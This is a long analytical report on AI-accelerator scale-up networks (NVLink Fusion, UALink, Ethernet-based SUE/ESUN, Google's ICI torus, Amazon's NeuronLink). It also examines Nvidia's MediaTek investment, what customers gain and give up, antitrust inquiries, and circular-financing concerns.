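*Link Wars* (2026) criticizes UALink for leaving important behavior unclear, such as when a transfer counts as complete, what order writes arrive in and what happens when a link briefly fails. These details matter because an accelerator that reads a result too early will calculate with old data. Xu and colleagues examined the newer version 2.0 and found that it does define ordering and completion. But the standard leaves each chip designer to decide how programs use these functions, so accelerators from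 two companies could both follow it and still need different software.

### UALink's missing switches

The UALink specification has developed faster than the products. Version 2.0, released in April 2026, added calculations inside the switches and support for chiplets, according to Converge Digest's *UALink 2.0 Adds In-Network Compute, Chiplet Support, and 200G Performance* (2026). The switch calculations are optional, so one UALink switch might perform a whole all-reduce while another only forwards data, and a customer would have to check each model. *UALink 2.0 Targets NVIDIA's Grip on AI Interconnects* expected meaningful volumes of UALink silicon in late 2026 and commercial products in 2027.

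Marvell was supposed to be one of the main suppliers of UALink switches. It planned to introduce its switch in the second half of 2026 and bought XConn Technologies partly to expand its UALink team, as Lightwave's *Marvell bolsters UALink switching portfolio with XConn Technologies deal* reported. On 4 December, *UALink adopters drop the technology as Marvell cancels native UALink switches* (Shilov, 2026) reported that Marvell had abandoned native UALink switches in favor of Ethernet-based products. Marvell's chief executive told investors that "Ethernet always wins", repeating an industry saying. Although Marvell is also one of Nvidia's NVLink Fusion partners, it is replacing the canceled switches with Ethernet rather than NVLink.

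AMD had already taken a similar route. Its Helios rack holds 72 MI455X accelerators, and the first systems carry UALink over Ethernet (Shilov, 2026, *AMD's Helios MI455X AI platform breaks cover, initial systems use UALink-over-Ethernet interconnects*). The accelerators still exchange UALink reads and writes, but send them inside Ethernet packets that an Ethernet switch can forward. UALink may therefore survive mainly as a way for accelerators to address each other's memory over an Ethernet network.

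### How Ethernet carries memory traffic

On an ordinary Ethernet network, an overloaded switch may drop packets, and the sender has to detect the loss and resend them. That is acceptable for many uses but too slow for chips waiting on an all-reduce. In April 2025, Broadcom published Scale-Up Ethernet (SUE), which adds the functions that memory traffic needs.

When an XPU writes to another XPU's memory, SUE circuits on the chip hold the write briefly and look for others going to the same destination. They pack these writes into one Ethernet packet with a short header and send it through a switch. Each link repairs its own errors and limits how much the sender can transmit, much as UALink does. The receiving XPU unpacks the writes and applies them to its memory.

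The Open Compute Project, a data-center hardware group, has divided the work between two specifications. ESUN (Ethernet for Scale-Up Networking), completed in March 2026, covers the packets' outer headers, the links and the switches. SUE-T, which developed from Broadcom's design and followed in October, covers how the XPU turns reads and writes into packets. ESUN doesn't define memory operations, so a chip designer needs SUE-T, UALink or something similar on top of it. Nvidia helped start ESUN, which lets it influence a rival to its own network.

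Ethernet's main advantage is the choice of switches. In June 2026, Marvell announced the Teralynx T100, an Ethernet switch chip with a capacity of 102.4 terabits per second, up to 512 ports and typical power consumption below 1,000 watts. Converge Digest reports that it supports both scale-out networks and ESUN. Connecting 72 XPUs at the speed of NVLink 6 would take 1,037 terabits per second, slightly more than the capacity of ten of these chips. Operators could also get switches from Broadcom, and their technicians already know how to run Ethernet.

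The usual objection to Ethernet is latency. Tom's Hardware's *UALink roadmap plots course to optimized AI data center interconnects* gives a round trip of about 2 microseconds or more for Ethernet, against a UALink target of less than 1. An all-reduce needs at least one round trip to collect the partial results and distribute the totals. If the whole operation must finish in 4 microseconds, the tightest limit in Xu and colleagues' example, Ethernet's extra microsecond takes up a quarter of that time.

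Broadcom claims much lower latency for its Tomahawk Ultra switch: 250 nanoseconds through the switch and less than 400 from one XPU to another with SUE. The figures differ partly because the sources mean different things by "Ethernet". Tom's Hardware describes systems in which a network adapter first translates memory instructions into RDMA, a method of copying data between machines, whereas SUE circuits on the XPU can handle those instructions without a separate adapter. Broadcom's figures are a supplier's claims about its own product, and an overloaded port would increase the delay.

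UALink and SUE both allow accelerators to connect directly, without a switch, although IEEE ComSoc claims that they don't. IEEE ComSoc also says they lack NVLink's memory coherence, which is a more serious difference. Coherence means that the hardware keeps all the cached copies of a piece of data consistent. A programmer who can't rely on it must tell the chips when to discard old copies. This is less of a problem for an all-reduce, where the software already coordinates every exchange, than for programs in which many chips update the same data unpredictably.

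### Google's torus

Google calls the network between its TPUs ICI (Inter-Chip Interconnect). Ironwood, the TPU introduced in 2025, can form a group of 9,216 chips, 128 times as many as in Nvidia's 72-GPU rack. Google reaches this size by connecting each TPU to only six neighbors.

The TPUs form a three-dimensional grid, each linked to its neighbors to the left and right, in front and behind, and above and below. Links also join the opposite faces of the grid, so every row becomes a ring. This shape is called a torus. A TPU sends data to a distant one by passing it through the TPUs in between. In a torus with eight TPUs along each side, 512 in total, any two TPUs are at most 12 steps apart.

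A torus suits the ring method of all-reduce, because each chip only ever sends to a neighbor. It is much less suitable for mixture-of-experts models, in which any chip may have to send tokens to any other. Suppose all 512 TPUs send equal amounts to one another. If the torus is cut in half, 256 TPUs are on each side, and half of what they send has to cross the cut. Only 128 links cross it, so each TPU can send no faster than one link can carry, or a sixth of its total bandwidth. For a torus with n chips along each side, the maximum share is

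share = 4/(3n)

which gives a third for 64 chips, a sixth for 512 and a twelfth for 4,096. Google lists 1.2 TB/s per Ironwood chip, counting both directions. In the 512-chip example, each chip could therefore send at most 100 GB/s, the same as an 800-gigabit network port. In a switched NVLink group, each chip could in principle use its full bandwidth, but only with 71 others.

Google builds the torus from blocks of 64 TPUs, using copper inside each block and optical fiber between blocks. The fibers run to optical circuit switches, in which tiny mirrors steer light from one fiber to another without reading the data. Before a job starts, Google can set the mirrors to join any healthy blocks into a torus of the right size. Software then sets one route for each pair of chips. If a link fails, traffic can take a detour of at most one extra step in each dimension.

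Much of this depends on Google controlling the chip, the compiler and the data center. The TPU's compiler schedules communication in advance, and Google has not published a general way for a program to read another TPU's memory. A MediaTek customer could copy the torus layout, but it would have to write that software itself.

### Amazon's NeuronLink

Amazon started with a torus and then changed to switches. Its Trainium2 server connects 16 chips in a four-by-four grid using NeuronLink, Amazon's private link, and an UltraServer joins four of these servers into a group of 64 chips. With Trainium3, which became available in December 2025, Amazon added its own switches and increased the group to as many as 144 chips. AWS lists 2.56 TB/s of link bandwidth per chip. The change makes sense for mixture-of-experts models because traffic between distant chips no longer has to pass through other chips.

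NeuronLink uses the same kind of electrical signals as PCIe. Each lane is slower than an NVLink or UALink lane, so a chip needs more lanes, but the technology is familiar and widely available. Amazon can pool the memory of several chips, and software schedules most of the copying between them. Amazon will also offer NVLink for Trainium4.

### The networks compared

The bandwidth figures in the table combine both directions. AMD announced the Helios bandwidth, while the maximum group sizes for UALink and SUE are limits from their specifications that no one has shown in a working system.

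| | NVLink 6 | UALink | Ethernet (SUE, ESUN) | Google ICI (Ironwood) | NeuronLink (Trainium3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Nvidia | UALink Consortium | Broadcom; Open Compute Project | Google | Amazon |
| Specification | Closed | Public, on the consortium's terms | Public | Closed, partly described in papers | Closed |
| Bandwidth per chip | 3.6 TB/s | 50 GB/s per lane; designer chooses the number | Designer chooses; 3.6 TB/s announced for Helios | 1.2 TB/s | 2.56 TB/s |
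| Largest group | 72 | 1,024 in the specification | 1,024 in SUE; 72 in Helios | 9,216 | 144 |
| Access to other chips' memory | Direct reads, writes and atomic operations | Direct reads, writes and atomic operations | The same in SUE; none defined in ESUN | No general interface published | Pooled memory, mostly copied by software |
| Products in December 2026 | Shipping | No native switches in volume | Switches on sale; Helios racks due in 2026 | In use | In use |
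| Main users | Nvidia's GPU customers | AMD, over Ethernet | AMD; Microsoft as an early Helios customer | Google and its cloud customers | Amazon and Anthropic |

Helios is listed under Ethernet because it uses Ethernet switches, although its accelerators use UALink's protocol. Hewlett Packard Enterprise plans to ship the rack with a switch it designed with Broadcom, according to EconoTimes' *HPE Among First to Ship AMD Helios Racks Globally With Juniper Networking*. In *Helios marks AMD's biggest AI infrastructure push yet*, Singal (2026) reported Microsoft's early deployment of the rack.

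### Why the bandwidth figures can mislead

Some makers and researchers count bandwidth in one direction and others count both. Devraj and colleagues, for example, give 900 GB/s for NVLink on Nvidia's B200 GPU, half Nvidia's headline figure. Network suppliers also tend to use bits where chip companies use bytes. Google's 1.2 TB/s is 9.6 terabits per second.

A link's raw speed includes bits that carry no data. UALink's lanes run at up to 212.5 gigabits per second, and about 6 percent of that goes to error correction and encoding. Packet headers further reduce the usable speed, as do pauses when the receiver has no buffer space.

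A chip's total bandwidth also doesn't show how fast it can send data to one other chip. Unlike an NVLink GPU, an Ironwood TPU divides its 1.2 TB/s among six neighbors, so its direct link to each one carries 200 GB/s, counting both directions.

### What independent researchers have measured

Xu and colleagues compared eleven families of scale-up networks using public documents. Some of them work for Huawei or Alibaba, which back competing designs, but readers can check the calculations against the specifications. One calculation counts the bytes each network must send to deliver 256 bytes of data. The baseline is RoCEv2, the usual way to run RDMA over Ethernet.

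| Format | Bytes sent | Useful share |
|---|---|---|
| RoCEv2 | 334 | 77% |
| SUE | At least 278–284 | At most 90–92% |
| SUE-T over ESUN | At least 302 | At most 85% |
| UALink, with nothing else in the unit | 640 | 40% |

UALink's result looks poor because a single 256-byte transfer occupies a whole 640-byte unit. If a second transfer of the same size shared the unit, the useful share would rise to 80 percent, so a busy link should do much better than the table suggests. The Ethernet figures are upper limits because the public documents leave out some fields. Nvidia has not published enough about NVLink's current packets for anyone to make the same calculation.

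Hardware measurements are scarcer. *ScaleWire* (2026) used published results from ETH-X, an Ethernet prototype with four programmable chips and a 400-gigabit switch. When all four chips exchanged data, each reached about 345 gigabits per second, or 86 percent of the rated speed. A simulator built to match the prototype reproduced those results with an average error of 3 percent.

In the simulator, packing writes together became less effective as the group grew. The average number of writes per packet fell from 14.8 with eight XPUs to 1.04 with 1,024, because each XPU had less data for any one destination. With 256-byte writes and SUE's minimum overhead of 22 bytes, headers would rise from less than 1 percent of the traffic to about 8 percent. That loss is tolerable, but the XPUs and switches would also have to process about 14 times as many packets for the same data. The prototype had only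 four hosts, so the results for large groups come only from simulation.

Neither study ran the same AI model over NVLink and an open network. Helios should allow a better comparison because it has the same number of accelerators and announced bandwidth as Nvidia's rack. The accelerators and their software would still differ, so a tester would have to separate their effects from the network's.

### Can open networks arrive in time?

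Supporters of open networks point to the history of Ethernet and InfiniBand. Futurum's *Marvell’s XConn Buy Yields a Two-Pronged Open Fabric Play Against NVLink* argues that InfiniBand performed better but Ethernet won most of the market because it was cheaper, more flexible and easier to obtain. Scale-up networks could follow the same pattern, with NVLink staying fastest while several suppliers compete to sell switches that are good enough. AMD's decision to use Ethernet for Helios gives those suppliers a large buyer before any custom XPU arrives.

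The comparison with InfiniBand and Ethernet is weaker than it looks, because those two competed over scale-out networks, where programs can often keep calculating while data is in transit. Chips in a scale-up group spend more time waiting for one another, so a small difference in latency slows them down more. Competition may also be limited because Broadcom is both a leading supplier of Ethernet switches and MediaTek's largest rival as a design partner. A customer that chose MediaTek to avoid Broadcom could still end up buying Broadcom's switches.

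A pod of 1,024 accelerators, like a larger NVLink group, needs optical links between racks. Xu and colleagues cite failure rates for active optical cables up to a hundred times those of short copper ones. An open specification that allows large groups doesn't make these links more reliable, so a customer's first systems will probably be about the size of Nvidia's.

The argument that open standards are too late depends on how early chip designers must choose a network. An XPU started now would probably reach volume production after early 2028, by which time UALink products should have been on sale for a year. But its designers must choose well before then, without a native UALink switch to test. If they had relied on Marvell's switch, they would now need another supplier or an Ethernet version of the connection. SUE-T is only two months old and still lacks congestion control for networks with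 several layers of switches. NVLink 7 is planned for 2027, so an open network that matches NVLink 6 that year could already be a generation behind.

These arguments count heavily against native UALink and much less against Ethernet, whose switches a design team can buy and test today. A company can also delay the decision by putting the network circuits on a separate chiplet. As long as the chiplets use compatible messages, the compute die could stay largely the same while the company waits to see which switches reach the market. UALink 2.0 includes a chiplet specification, and Synopsys, which supplies ready-made circuits, supports UALink.

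## What Nvidia gains and what its customers give up

An XPU usually does work that a GPU could have done, so NVLink Fusion helps customers replace Nvidia's most profitable product. Nvidia is betting that many of them will build XPUs anyway, and that those who stop buying its GPUs may still buy its chiplets, switches, CPUs and network adapters. Whether the bet succeeds depends mostly on how many of those customers would have stayed with GPUs without NVLink Fusion.

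### Why Nvidia might help its customers leave

Ryan Shrout of Shrout Research told GamesBeat that the MediaTek deal could put Nvidia's links and memory inside chips designed as alternatives to its GPUs. Nvidia would then earn money even when customers choose those chips over its GPUs. Shrout expects this to be worth more than Nvidia's $3.5 billion investment over time. Patrick Moorhead of Moor Insights & Strategy made a similar point about revenue and added that each such chip helps make NVLink a standard.

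Peddie (2026) argues in *Nvidia invests $3.5B in MediaTek* that Nvidia's control over AI data centers will come less from the accelerator than from the links, memory, racks and software around it, which customers will need no matter who makes the chip.

The argument is strongest if customers can already leave Nvidia without its help, and some can. *AWS Challenger* (Chen, Shan and Gao, 2026) reports that Amazon's Trainium3 and Google's TPUs match or beat Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell-generation system, on the total cost of generating tokens in some of its tests. Both chips use their owners' private networks, so Nvidia could not have stopped them by withholding NVLink. Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin should narrow or reverse the gap. Haranas reports that Matt Garman of AWS said it runs models two and a half times as fast as GB300, although the cost per token also depends on the system's price.

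### Nvidia's revenue from a GPU rack and an XPU rack

Nvidia's contract prices are not public, so the prices in this comparison are assumed round numbers that add up to about $4 million for a current rack of 72 GPUs. The minimum XPU rack contains only the Nvidia parts that NVLink requires, while the fuller version also uses Nvidia's CPUs and network adapters.

| Nvidia parts | Assumed price each | GPU rack | XPU rack, fuller version | XPU rack, minimum |
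|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 GPUs | $45,000 | $3.24 million | – | – |
| 72 Fusion chiplets | $2,000 | – | $0.14 million | $0.14 million |
| 36 NVLink switch chips | $8,000 | $0.29 million | $0.29 million | $0.29 million |
| 36 CPUs | $8,000 | $0.29 million | $0.29 million | – |
| Network adapters, per accelerator | $2,500 | $0.18 million | $0.18 million | – |
| Total | | $4.00 million | $0.90 million | $0.43 million |
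| Total per accelerator | | $55,500 | $12,500 | $6,000 |

The calculation leaves out any license fee, income from NVHBM, and the switches that connect racks to one another. Nvidia's accounts provide a rough check on the proportions. In the quarter ending in October 2025, networking brought in $8.2 billion of its $51.2 billion in data-center revenue, or 16 percent. In the assumed GPU rack, switches and adapters make up 12 percent, but the 16 percent also includes equipment outside the rack.

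On these prices, an XPU rack earns Nvidia between a ninth and a quarter of what a GPU rack does. The program increases Nvidia's revenue only if the share of XPU racks that would otherwise have held GPUs stays below

p = X/G

where X is Nvidia's revenue from an XPU rack and G is its revenue from a GPU rack. For the minimum version, p is 11 percent. If Nvidia supplies 100 such racks, it receives $43 million, and losing 11 GPU racks would cost it $44 million. With Nvidia's CPUs and adapters, p rises to about 22 percent. A large customer that negotiated half price on the minimum version would bring it down to about 5 percent.

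These limits are tight. If the easier route to an XPU persuaded even one in five customers to give up GPUs they would otherwise have bought, Nvidia would lose revenue on the minimum version. A shortage of GPUs relaxes the limits, because another buyer will buy the GPUs that the XPU customer doesn't. But an XPU started now will probably reach volume production in 2028 or later, and the shortage may be over by then.

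To earn the $3.5 billion in Shrout's comparison as revenue at the same prices, Nvidia would need to equip about 580,000 XPUs at $6,000 each, or 280,000 at $12,500. However, Nvidia has lent the $3.5 billion and should get it back, so it gives up only the interest, roughly $0.76 billion over five years at 4 percent. At Nvidia's usual gross margin of about 75 percent, the profit on some 170,000 XPUs would cover that interest even with the $6,000 minimum version. One large customer could order that many. But this counts only XPUs that would not have used NVLink without the investment, and MediaTek had offered NVLink Fusion since 2025.

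Nvidia may also gain in two ways the table doesn't show. Every XPU that uses NVLink means one fewer sale for suppliers of UALink or Ethernet scale-up switches, which need volume to fund their next generation. An operator that has built its data centers around Nvidia's racks can also easily go back to Nvidia's GPUs if its own chip underperforms.

### What the customer gets

A customer avoids most of the work of developing a scale-up network and a rack, and the time saved may be worth more than the engineering saved. Suppose that ready-made parts let a customer deploy 100,000 XPUs six months earlier, and that each XPU saves $15,000 a year compared with using GPUs. The head start would be worth $750 million. The required Nvidia parts would cost $600 million at the assumed prices, but the customer would have to pay something for any other network too. A company that already has a working network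 gains much less.

The customer also gets a rack design that its data centers may already use, so it can install GPUs if its XPU is late. The technology's record is mixed, although Nvidia calls it proven. SemiAnalysis reported in December 2025 that the backplane of the GB200 rack, which carries the NVLink connections, had been unreliable and took time to debug and repair. For Trainium3, Amazon reserved 16 of each chip's 80 backplane lanes as spares. Nvidia has since redesigned its rack, and adopters will get the improvements along with any remaining faults.

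### What the customer gives up

According to SemiAnalysis, Amazon designed its Trainium3 rack to accept several kinds of switch. It could start with one from Astera Labs, use a Broadcom model if that was unavailable, and later install larger switches or UALink ones in the same racks. An NVLink customer lacks this freedom because it can buy its switches only from Nvidia, and it has no quick remedy if they are faulty or in short supply.

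Depending on one supplier also makes it harder for the customer to negotiate prices, especially once it has designed its compute die around the Fusion chiplet. If Nvidia raised the price of the required parts by half, a customer with 200,000 XPUs on order would pay another $600 million. Redesigning the chip for a different network might cost $150 million in engineering. But if the redesign took a year, and each XPU saves $15,000 a year, the delay would cost $3 billion in lost savings, so the customer would do better to pay the higher price.

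A long contract signed before the design starts would limit this risk. The prospect of further business would also limit it, since a customer that felt cheated could choose Ethernet for its next chip. Amazon has more protection than most because it is developing Trainium4 for both NVLink and UALink. It is also used to obtaining favorable terms. SemiAnalysis estimated that warrants from Astera Labs, which let Amazon buy shares cheaply as it places orders, amounted to a discount of about 23 percent. A startup whose only chip supports a single network could not expect such terms.

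Nvidia's timetable matters too, because its own GPUs will normally get each new NVLink generation first, as Vera Rubin did.

Customers must also share some of their plans with Nvidia, a competitor. To order chiplets, a company has to say roughly how many XPUs it will build and when. Nvidia's engineers may learn more while helping to find faults, including how much data the XPU exchanges and which problems are delaying it. Nvidia could use this information to time a price cut or set a target for its next GPU. Confidentiality agreements normally forbid this, but a customer would struggle to prove that Nvidia had used its order forecasts to time a price cut. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) raised a similar concern in 2021 when it sued to stop Nvidia from buying Arm, whose licensees include Nvidia's competitors. Nvidia abandoned the purchase two months later.

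The MediaTek deal mainly creates dependence for a customer that puts the Fusion chiplet in its XPU, and critics sometimes overstate the lock-in beyond that. Patrizio (2026) points out in *Nvidia invests $3.5B in MediaTek to extend its grip on AI* that NVLink Fusion will not connect to AMD's processors. This is a limit inside an NVLink group, but an operator can still put AMD racks in the same data center and join them over Ethernet. IEEE ComSoc argues that the bond and the NVLink license tie MediaTek to Nvidia and take away its "architectural independence", but the evidence for this is thin. The bond carries no vote, MediaTek also supports UALink, and its largest AI customer doesn't use NVLink.

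### How Nvidia answers

When asked whether custom XPUs compete with its GPUs, Nvidia rejected the premise and called itself "an infrastructure provider, not a chip builder", according to Peddie. That description fits what Nvidia would sell to an XPU customer better than it fits its present business, because GPUs bring in 81 percent of the revenue from the assumed GPU rack.

Nvidia's main answer to the charge of lock-in is that adopters can take as much or as little of the platform as they want. This is true of the CPU, the network adapters and the memory, which customers can get from other suppliers, but not of the chiplet and the switches, the two parts with no substitute.

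A better defense is that the customer would depend on someone anyway, either a supplier such as Broadcom or its own network specialists. But a customer that uses Ethernet can change its switch supplier.

### Amazon's agreement

Amazon is the most important adopter of NVLink Fusion. In December 2025, Nvidia announced that AWS would support it for Trainium4 and other chips Amazon designs. The partnership covers several generations, according to ServeTheHome.

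On 26 August 2026, five days before the MediaTek announcement, Amazon and Nvidia expanded their partnership. Amazon plans to deploy 2 million Nvidia GPUs in 2027 and 2028, on top of the more than 1 million it announced in March. The Bloomberg report that TrendForce cites refers to "components", but Amazon's statement specifies GPUs. Amazon will also offer Nvidia's Vera CPUs and work with NVHBM. On 1 December, Buck (2026) repeated the plan for 2 million GPUs in *NVIDIA and AWS Bring Vera Rubin to General Availability on Amazon EC2*.

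The companies did not disclose the financial terms, but Сизов (2026), in *Amazon потроїв замовлення чіпів Nvidia через «зростаючий попит»*, estimates that the order is worth tens of billions of dollars. At the assumed $45,000 each, the GPUs would cost $90 billion. If Amazon instead installed 2 million Trainium4 chips with Nvidia's chiplets and switches, Nvidia would receive about $12 billion. Nvidia would therefore receive much more from selling Amazon GPUs, but NVLink Fusion gives it some income when Amazon uses its own chips instead.

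The agreement partly supports Nvidia's case, because Amazon is expanding its GPU fleet and its own chip program at the same time. But Amazon is also becoming a more direct competitor. It will sell Trainium3 to other companies in 2027 instead of only renting it out, according to *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* (Xie, Ahmad and Chu, 2026). If it later did the same with the NVLink version of Trainium4, Nvidia would be supplying parts for a chip that competes for its GPU customers outside Amazon's cloud as well as within it.

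### The other adopters

Nvidia has many partners, but most don't make XPUs. Some sell design services or ready-made circuits. Others plan CPUs that would work beside Nvidia's GPUs, which helps Nvidia sell GPUs.

| Company | Date of announcement | Role | Latest announced state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alchip, Astera Labs, Cadence and Synopsys | May 2025 | Design services, circuits and tools | On offer |
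| Marvell | May 2025, expanded March 2026 | Design partner for XPUs; networking | On offer |
| MediaTek | May 2025, expanded August 2026 | Design partner for XPUs | On offer; in talks with customers |
| Fujitsu | May 2025 | MONAKA, a 2-nanometer Arm-based CPU | In development |
| Qualcomm | May 2025 | Data-center CPU | Planned |
| Intel | September 2025 | x86 data-center CPUs | Planned |
| Samsung | October 2025 | Design and manufacture of custom CPUs and XPUs | Services announced |
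| Arm | November 2025 | CPU designs that licensees can connect to NVLink | Designs announced |
| Amazon | December 2025 | Trainium4 | In development; production from the second half of 2027 |
| d-Matrix | 2026 | Raptor XPU | In development |

The table lists only Amazon and d-Matrix with an XPU of their own. Press accounts can make adoption sound further along than it is. Parameter wrote in December 2025 that Intel, Qualcomm and AWS had adopted NVLink, when all three had only announced plans to do so. IEEE ComSoc describes Trainium4 as already integrated with NVLink Fusion, although Amazon is still developing the chip.

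### Who has stayed out

Google has the largest XPU program outside NVLink Fusion and runs it on its own network. Microsoft chose Ethernet for the scale-up network of Maia 200, the accelerator it introduced in January 2026. OpenAI and Broadcom also chose Ethernet for the racks they announced in October 2025.

AMD and Broadcom have commercial reasons to avoid NVLink Fusion. AMD's GPUs compete with Nvidia's, and Broadcom sells the Ethernet switches that would replace NVLink. ABI Research attributes the creation of UALink to a wider search for alternatives in a market that Nvidia dominates.

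Apart from Amazon, the most likely buyers of NVLink Fusion are therefore companies building their first large XPU. That may suit Nvidia, because those companies need the most help and have the least bargaining power. But they are also the most likely to have bought GPUs otherwise, and the program costs Nvidia money when it replaces GPU sales.

### Competition law

Competition authorities could object to NVLink Fusion if Nvidia used its strength in GPUs to win the market for scale-up networks. Suppose a customer buys $10 billion of GPUs and needs a $600 million network for its XPUs. A 5 percent discount on the GPUs for choosing NVLink would save the customer $500 million. A rival with equally good technology would have to sell its whole network for $100 million to match the offer. Whether such a discount is illegal depends on Nvidia's market power and on the harm to competitors and customers.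 The Amazon announcement doesn't mention such a discount, but the prices are secret.

The US Department of Justice has been investigating Nvidia's broader practices for years, according to Hess (2026) in *Nvidia under probe by US justice officials over Hugging Face acquisition*. The department is also reviewing Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Tom's Hardware's *Dept of Justice reportedly probes Nvidia over $13 billion Hugging Face* lists pressure on customers among the concerns.

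A third inquiry concerns how Nvidia structures its investments. The Justice Department is examining whether Nvidia designed a licensing deal with Groq, a startup that makes AI chips, to avoid an antitrust review. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* that Nvidia also hired Groq's founder, Jonathan Ross. The deal was worth $17 billion, according to Kitson (2026) in *US investigates Nvidia deal with Groq over possible antitrust violation*.

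In November, three Justice Department proceedings could involve Nvidia, including an antitrust investigation, according to Seyfferth (2026) in *Semafor*. Nieuws.nl's *Nvidia dreigt met onderzoeken van Amerikaanse justitie* (2026) adds that criminal prosecution did not seem likely for the time being. Senior Democrats in Congress opened a separate inquiry into the Trump administration's dealings with Nvidia (Law360, *Top Dems Launch Probe Into Trump Admin's Nvidia Dealings*), but it concerns the government's conduct more than competition.

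American regulators have also approved an investment in an NVLink partner. The FTC cleared Nvidia's purchase of Intel shares in December 2025.

China has taken the most direct action on networking. In 2020 its market regulator let Nvidia buy Mellanox, a maker of InfiniBand equipment, on condition that Nvidia did not force customers to buy GPUs and networking together. In September 2025 the regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken the competition law and the terms of that approval, and said it would investigate further. The announcement came during trade talks with the United States, so politics may have influenced the timing.

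In late 2024, the European Commission asked Nvidia's customers and rivals whether the company bundled its products, according to Reuters. That December, the Commission unconditionally approved Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, which makes software for sharing GPUs among tasks.

The American cases reported in the autumn of 2026 concern Groq, Hugging Face and Nvidia's general conduct. The MediaTek bond would probably not trigger a merger review by itself. American rules generally require a company to give notice when it converts a large enough holding of bonds into voting shares, but not when it buys the bonds. Taiwan's law covers share purchases mainly when the buyer reaches a third of the votes or gains control of the business, and Nvidia would hold about 1.5 percent of MediaTek after conversion. Regulators can still act against unfair terms or bundling without a merger, so they are more likely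 to examine Nvidia's contracts with XPU customers than the bond.

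## Whether the investment is circular financing

Investors have worried more about how much of its own demand Nvidia pays for than about its power over its customers. Rooprai reported that the MediaTek deal could add to concern about circular financing, in which a supplier invests in companies that then buy its products or help to sell them. That description fits some of Nvidia's investments fairly well, but it fits MediaTek poorly because MediaTek is not a large buyer of GPUs and the published terms do not oblige it to buy anything from Nvidia.

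### How a supplier can finance its own sales

Suppose a chip supplier sells $10 billion of chips a year to customers who pay with their own money. It then buys $2 billion of new shares in a startup that rents out computing power.

1. The startup spends the $2 billion on the supplier's chips.
2. The supplier reports sales of $12 billion, so it seems to have grown by 20 percent.
3. Investors see the growth and pay more for shares in both companies, which helps the startup raise money for another order.
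4. If too few people rent the startup's computers, it stops ordering. The supplier loses those sales just as its shares in the startup lose their value.

With a gross margin of 75 percent, about the same as Nvidia's, the supplier spends only $0.5 billion making those chips. It reports a gross profit of $1.5 billion and owns shares it bought for $2 billion, but its cash has fallen by only $0.5 billion. If the startup does well, the supplier has acquired the stake very cheaply. If the startup fails, the supplier writes off $2 billion, which cancels the earlier profit and leaves a loss of $0.5 billion, the cost of making the chips.

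Financing a customer is suspicious when the customer has no realistic way to pay for the product out of its own income. Otherwise it can be ordinary business. Car makers routinely lend to their buyers, and nobody takes those loans as a sign of weak demand for cars.

### Lucent's loans to telephone companies

Telecom equipment makers ran into this trouble around 2000. By September 2000, Lucent, AT&T's former equipment business, had promised its customers up to $8.1 billion in loans and guarantees. Many of these customers were young companies building networks faster than they could find subscribers.

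Winstar, which sold wireless connections to office buildings, was one of the largest borrowers. In 1998 Lucent agreed to lend Winstar up to $2 billion, much of it for Lucent's equipment and services. Winstar went bankrupt in April 2001. American courts later found that Lucent had pressed Winstar to order equipment it did not yet need so that Lucent could report more revenue.

Lucent's revenue fell from $28.9 billion in its 2000 financial year to $12.3 billion in 2002. The loans didn't cause all of that decline, because customers who had paid in cash also cut their spending. But the loans made the slump worse, because borrowers defaulted in the same years that Lucent's sales fell.

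### Nvidia's investments since 2025

The table lists some of Nvidia's largest announced investments. Several depend on conditions, so Nvidia may not have paid the full amounts.

| Company | Announced | Amount | Form | What the company buys or adopts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | February 2026 | $30 billion | Equity | 5 gigawatts of computing capacity on Nvidia systems |
| Anthropic | November 2025 | Up to $10 billion | Equity | Up to 1 gigawatt of capacity on Nvidia systems |
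| Intel | September 2025 | $5 billion | Equity | NVLink for data-center CPUs; Nvidia graphics in PC chips |
| MediaTek | August 2026 | $3.5 billion | Convertible bond | NVLink Fusion; joint PC and car chips |
| Marvell | March 2026 | $2 billion | Equity | NVLink Fusion; joint work on optical links |
| CoreWeave | January 2026 | $2 billion | Equity | Nvidia systems for its cloud |
| Coherent and Lumentum | March 2026 | $2 billion each | Equity | Mainly sell optical parts to Nvidia |
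| Synopsys | December 2025 | $2 billion | Equity | Nvidia's computing platform for its chip-design software |
| Nokia | October 2025 | $1 billion | Equity | Nvidia computers for mobile networks |

OpenAI, Anthropic and CoreWeave come closest to the startup in the example, because they spend heavily on Nvidia's systems, directly or through cloud companies. In August 2025 Huang estimated Nvidia's share of a one-gigawatt data center at about $35 billion. At that price, OpenAI's 5 gigawatts would bring Nvidia $175 billion, and Nvidia's $30 billion investment in OpenAI would cover 17 percent of that. The equivalent figure for Anthropic could reach 29 percent. Most of the money therefore has to come from the companies' customers, other investors and lenders.

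The charge of circular financing applies least to Coherent and Lumentum, since Nvidia is their customer. Intel, Marvell and MediaTek are harder to classify because they can help sell Nvidia's technology without buying many GPUs themselves.

Nvidia spent $58.1 billion on other companies' stock in the nine months to 25 October 2026, nearly twelve times as much as a year earlier, according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies’ stock in 9 months*. Nvidia reported a net profit of $65.3 billion for the last three of those months, more than it spent on stock in all nine. The MediaTek bond equals about five days of that profit. The $58.1 billion may not include the bond, because a convertible bond is debt until its holder converts it.

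The portfolio has also grown through rising share prices. In its accounts for April, Nvidia valued its listed shares and private stakes at $73.6 billion, up from $35.1 billion three months earlier. *Nvidia Is the Central Bank to AI's Circular Economy* (Uberti, Mollica and Galkina, 2026) reports that the total had passed $100 billion by November, and counts at least 293 deals since 2023. At the end of September, Nvidia owned more than $48 billion of stock in eight listed companies, mostly partners that buy its products, and its stake in CoreWeave had reached 10 percent.

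Gains and losses on these holdings now affect Nvidia's profit. Its operating income rose 22 percent between the July and October quarters, but net income rose only 9 percent. Smaller investment gains probably explain much of the difference. Osmonbekov put the October quarter's net gain on equity at $1.8 billion, after a $1 billion loss on stakes that Nvidia can't readily sell.

### The guarantees are larger than the investments

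Nvidia has also promised to cover other companies' losses. Osmonbekov reported that Nvidia's credit guarantees had reached $118 billion, twice what it spent on stock in the nine months. Of that, $105 billion supports PORTS-Pike, a data-center project in Ohio that will use Nvidia's equipment.

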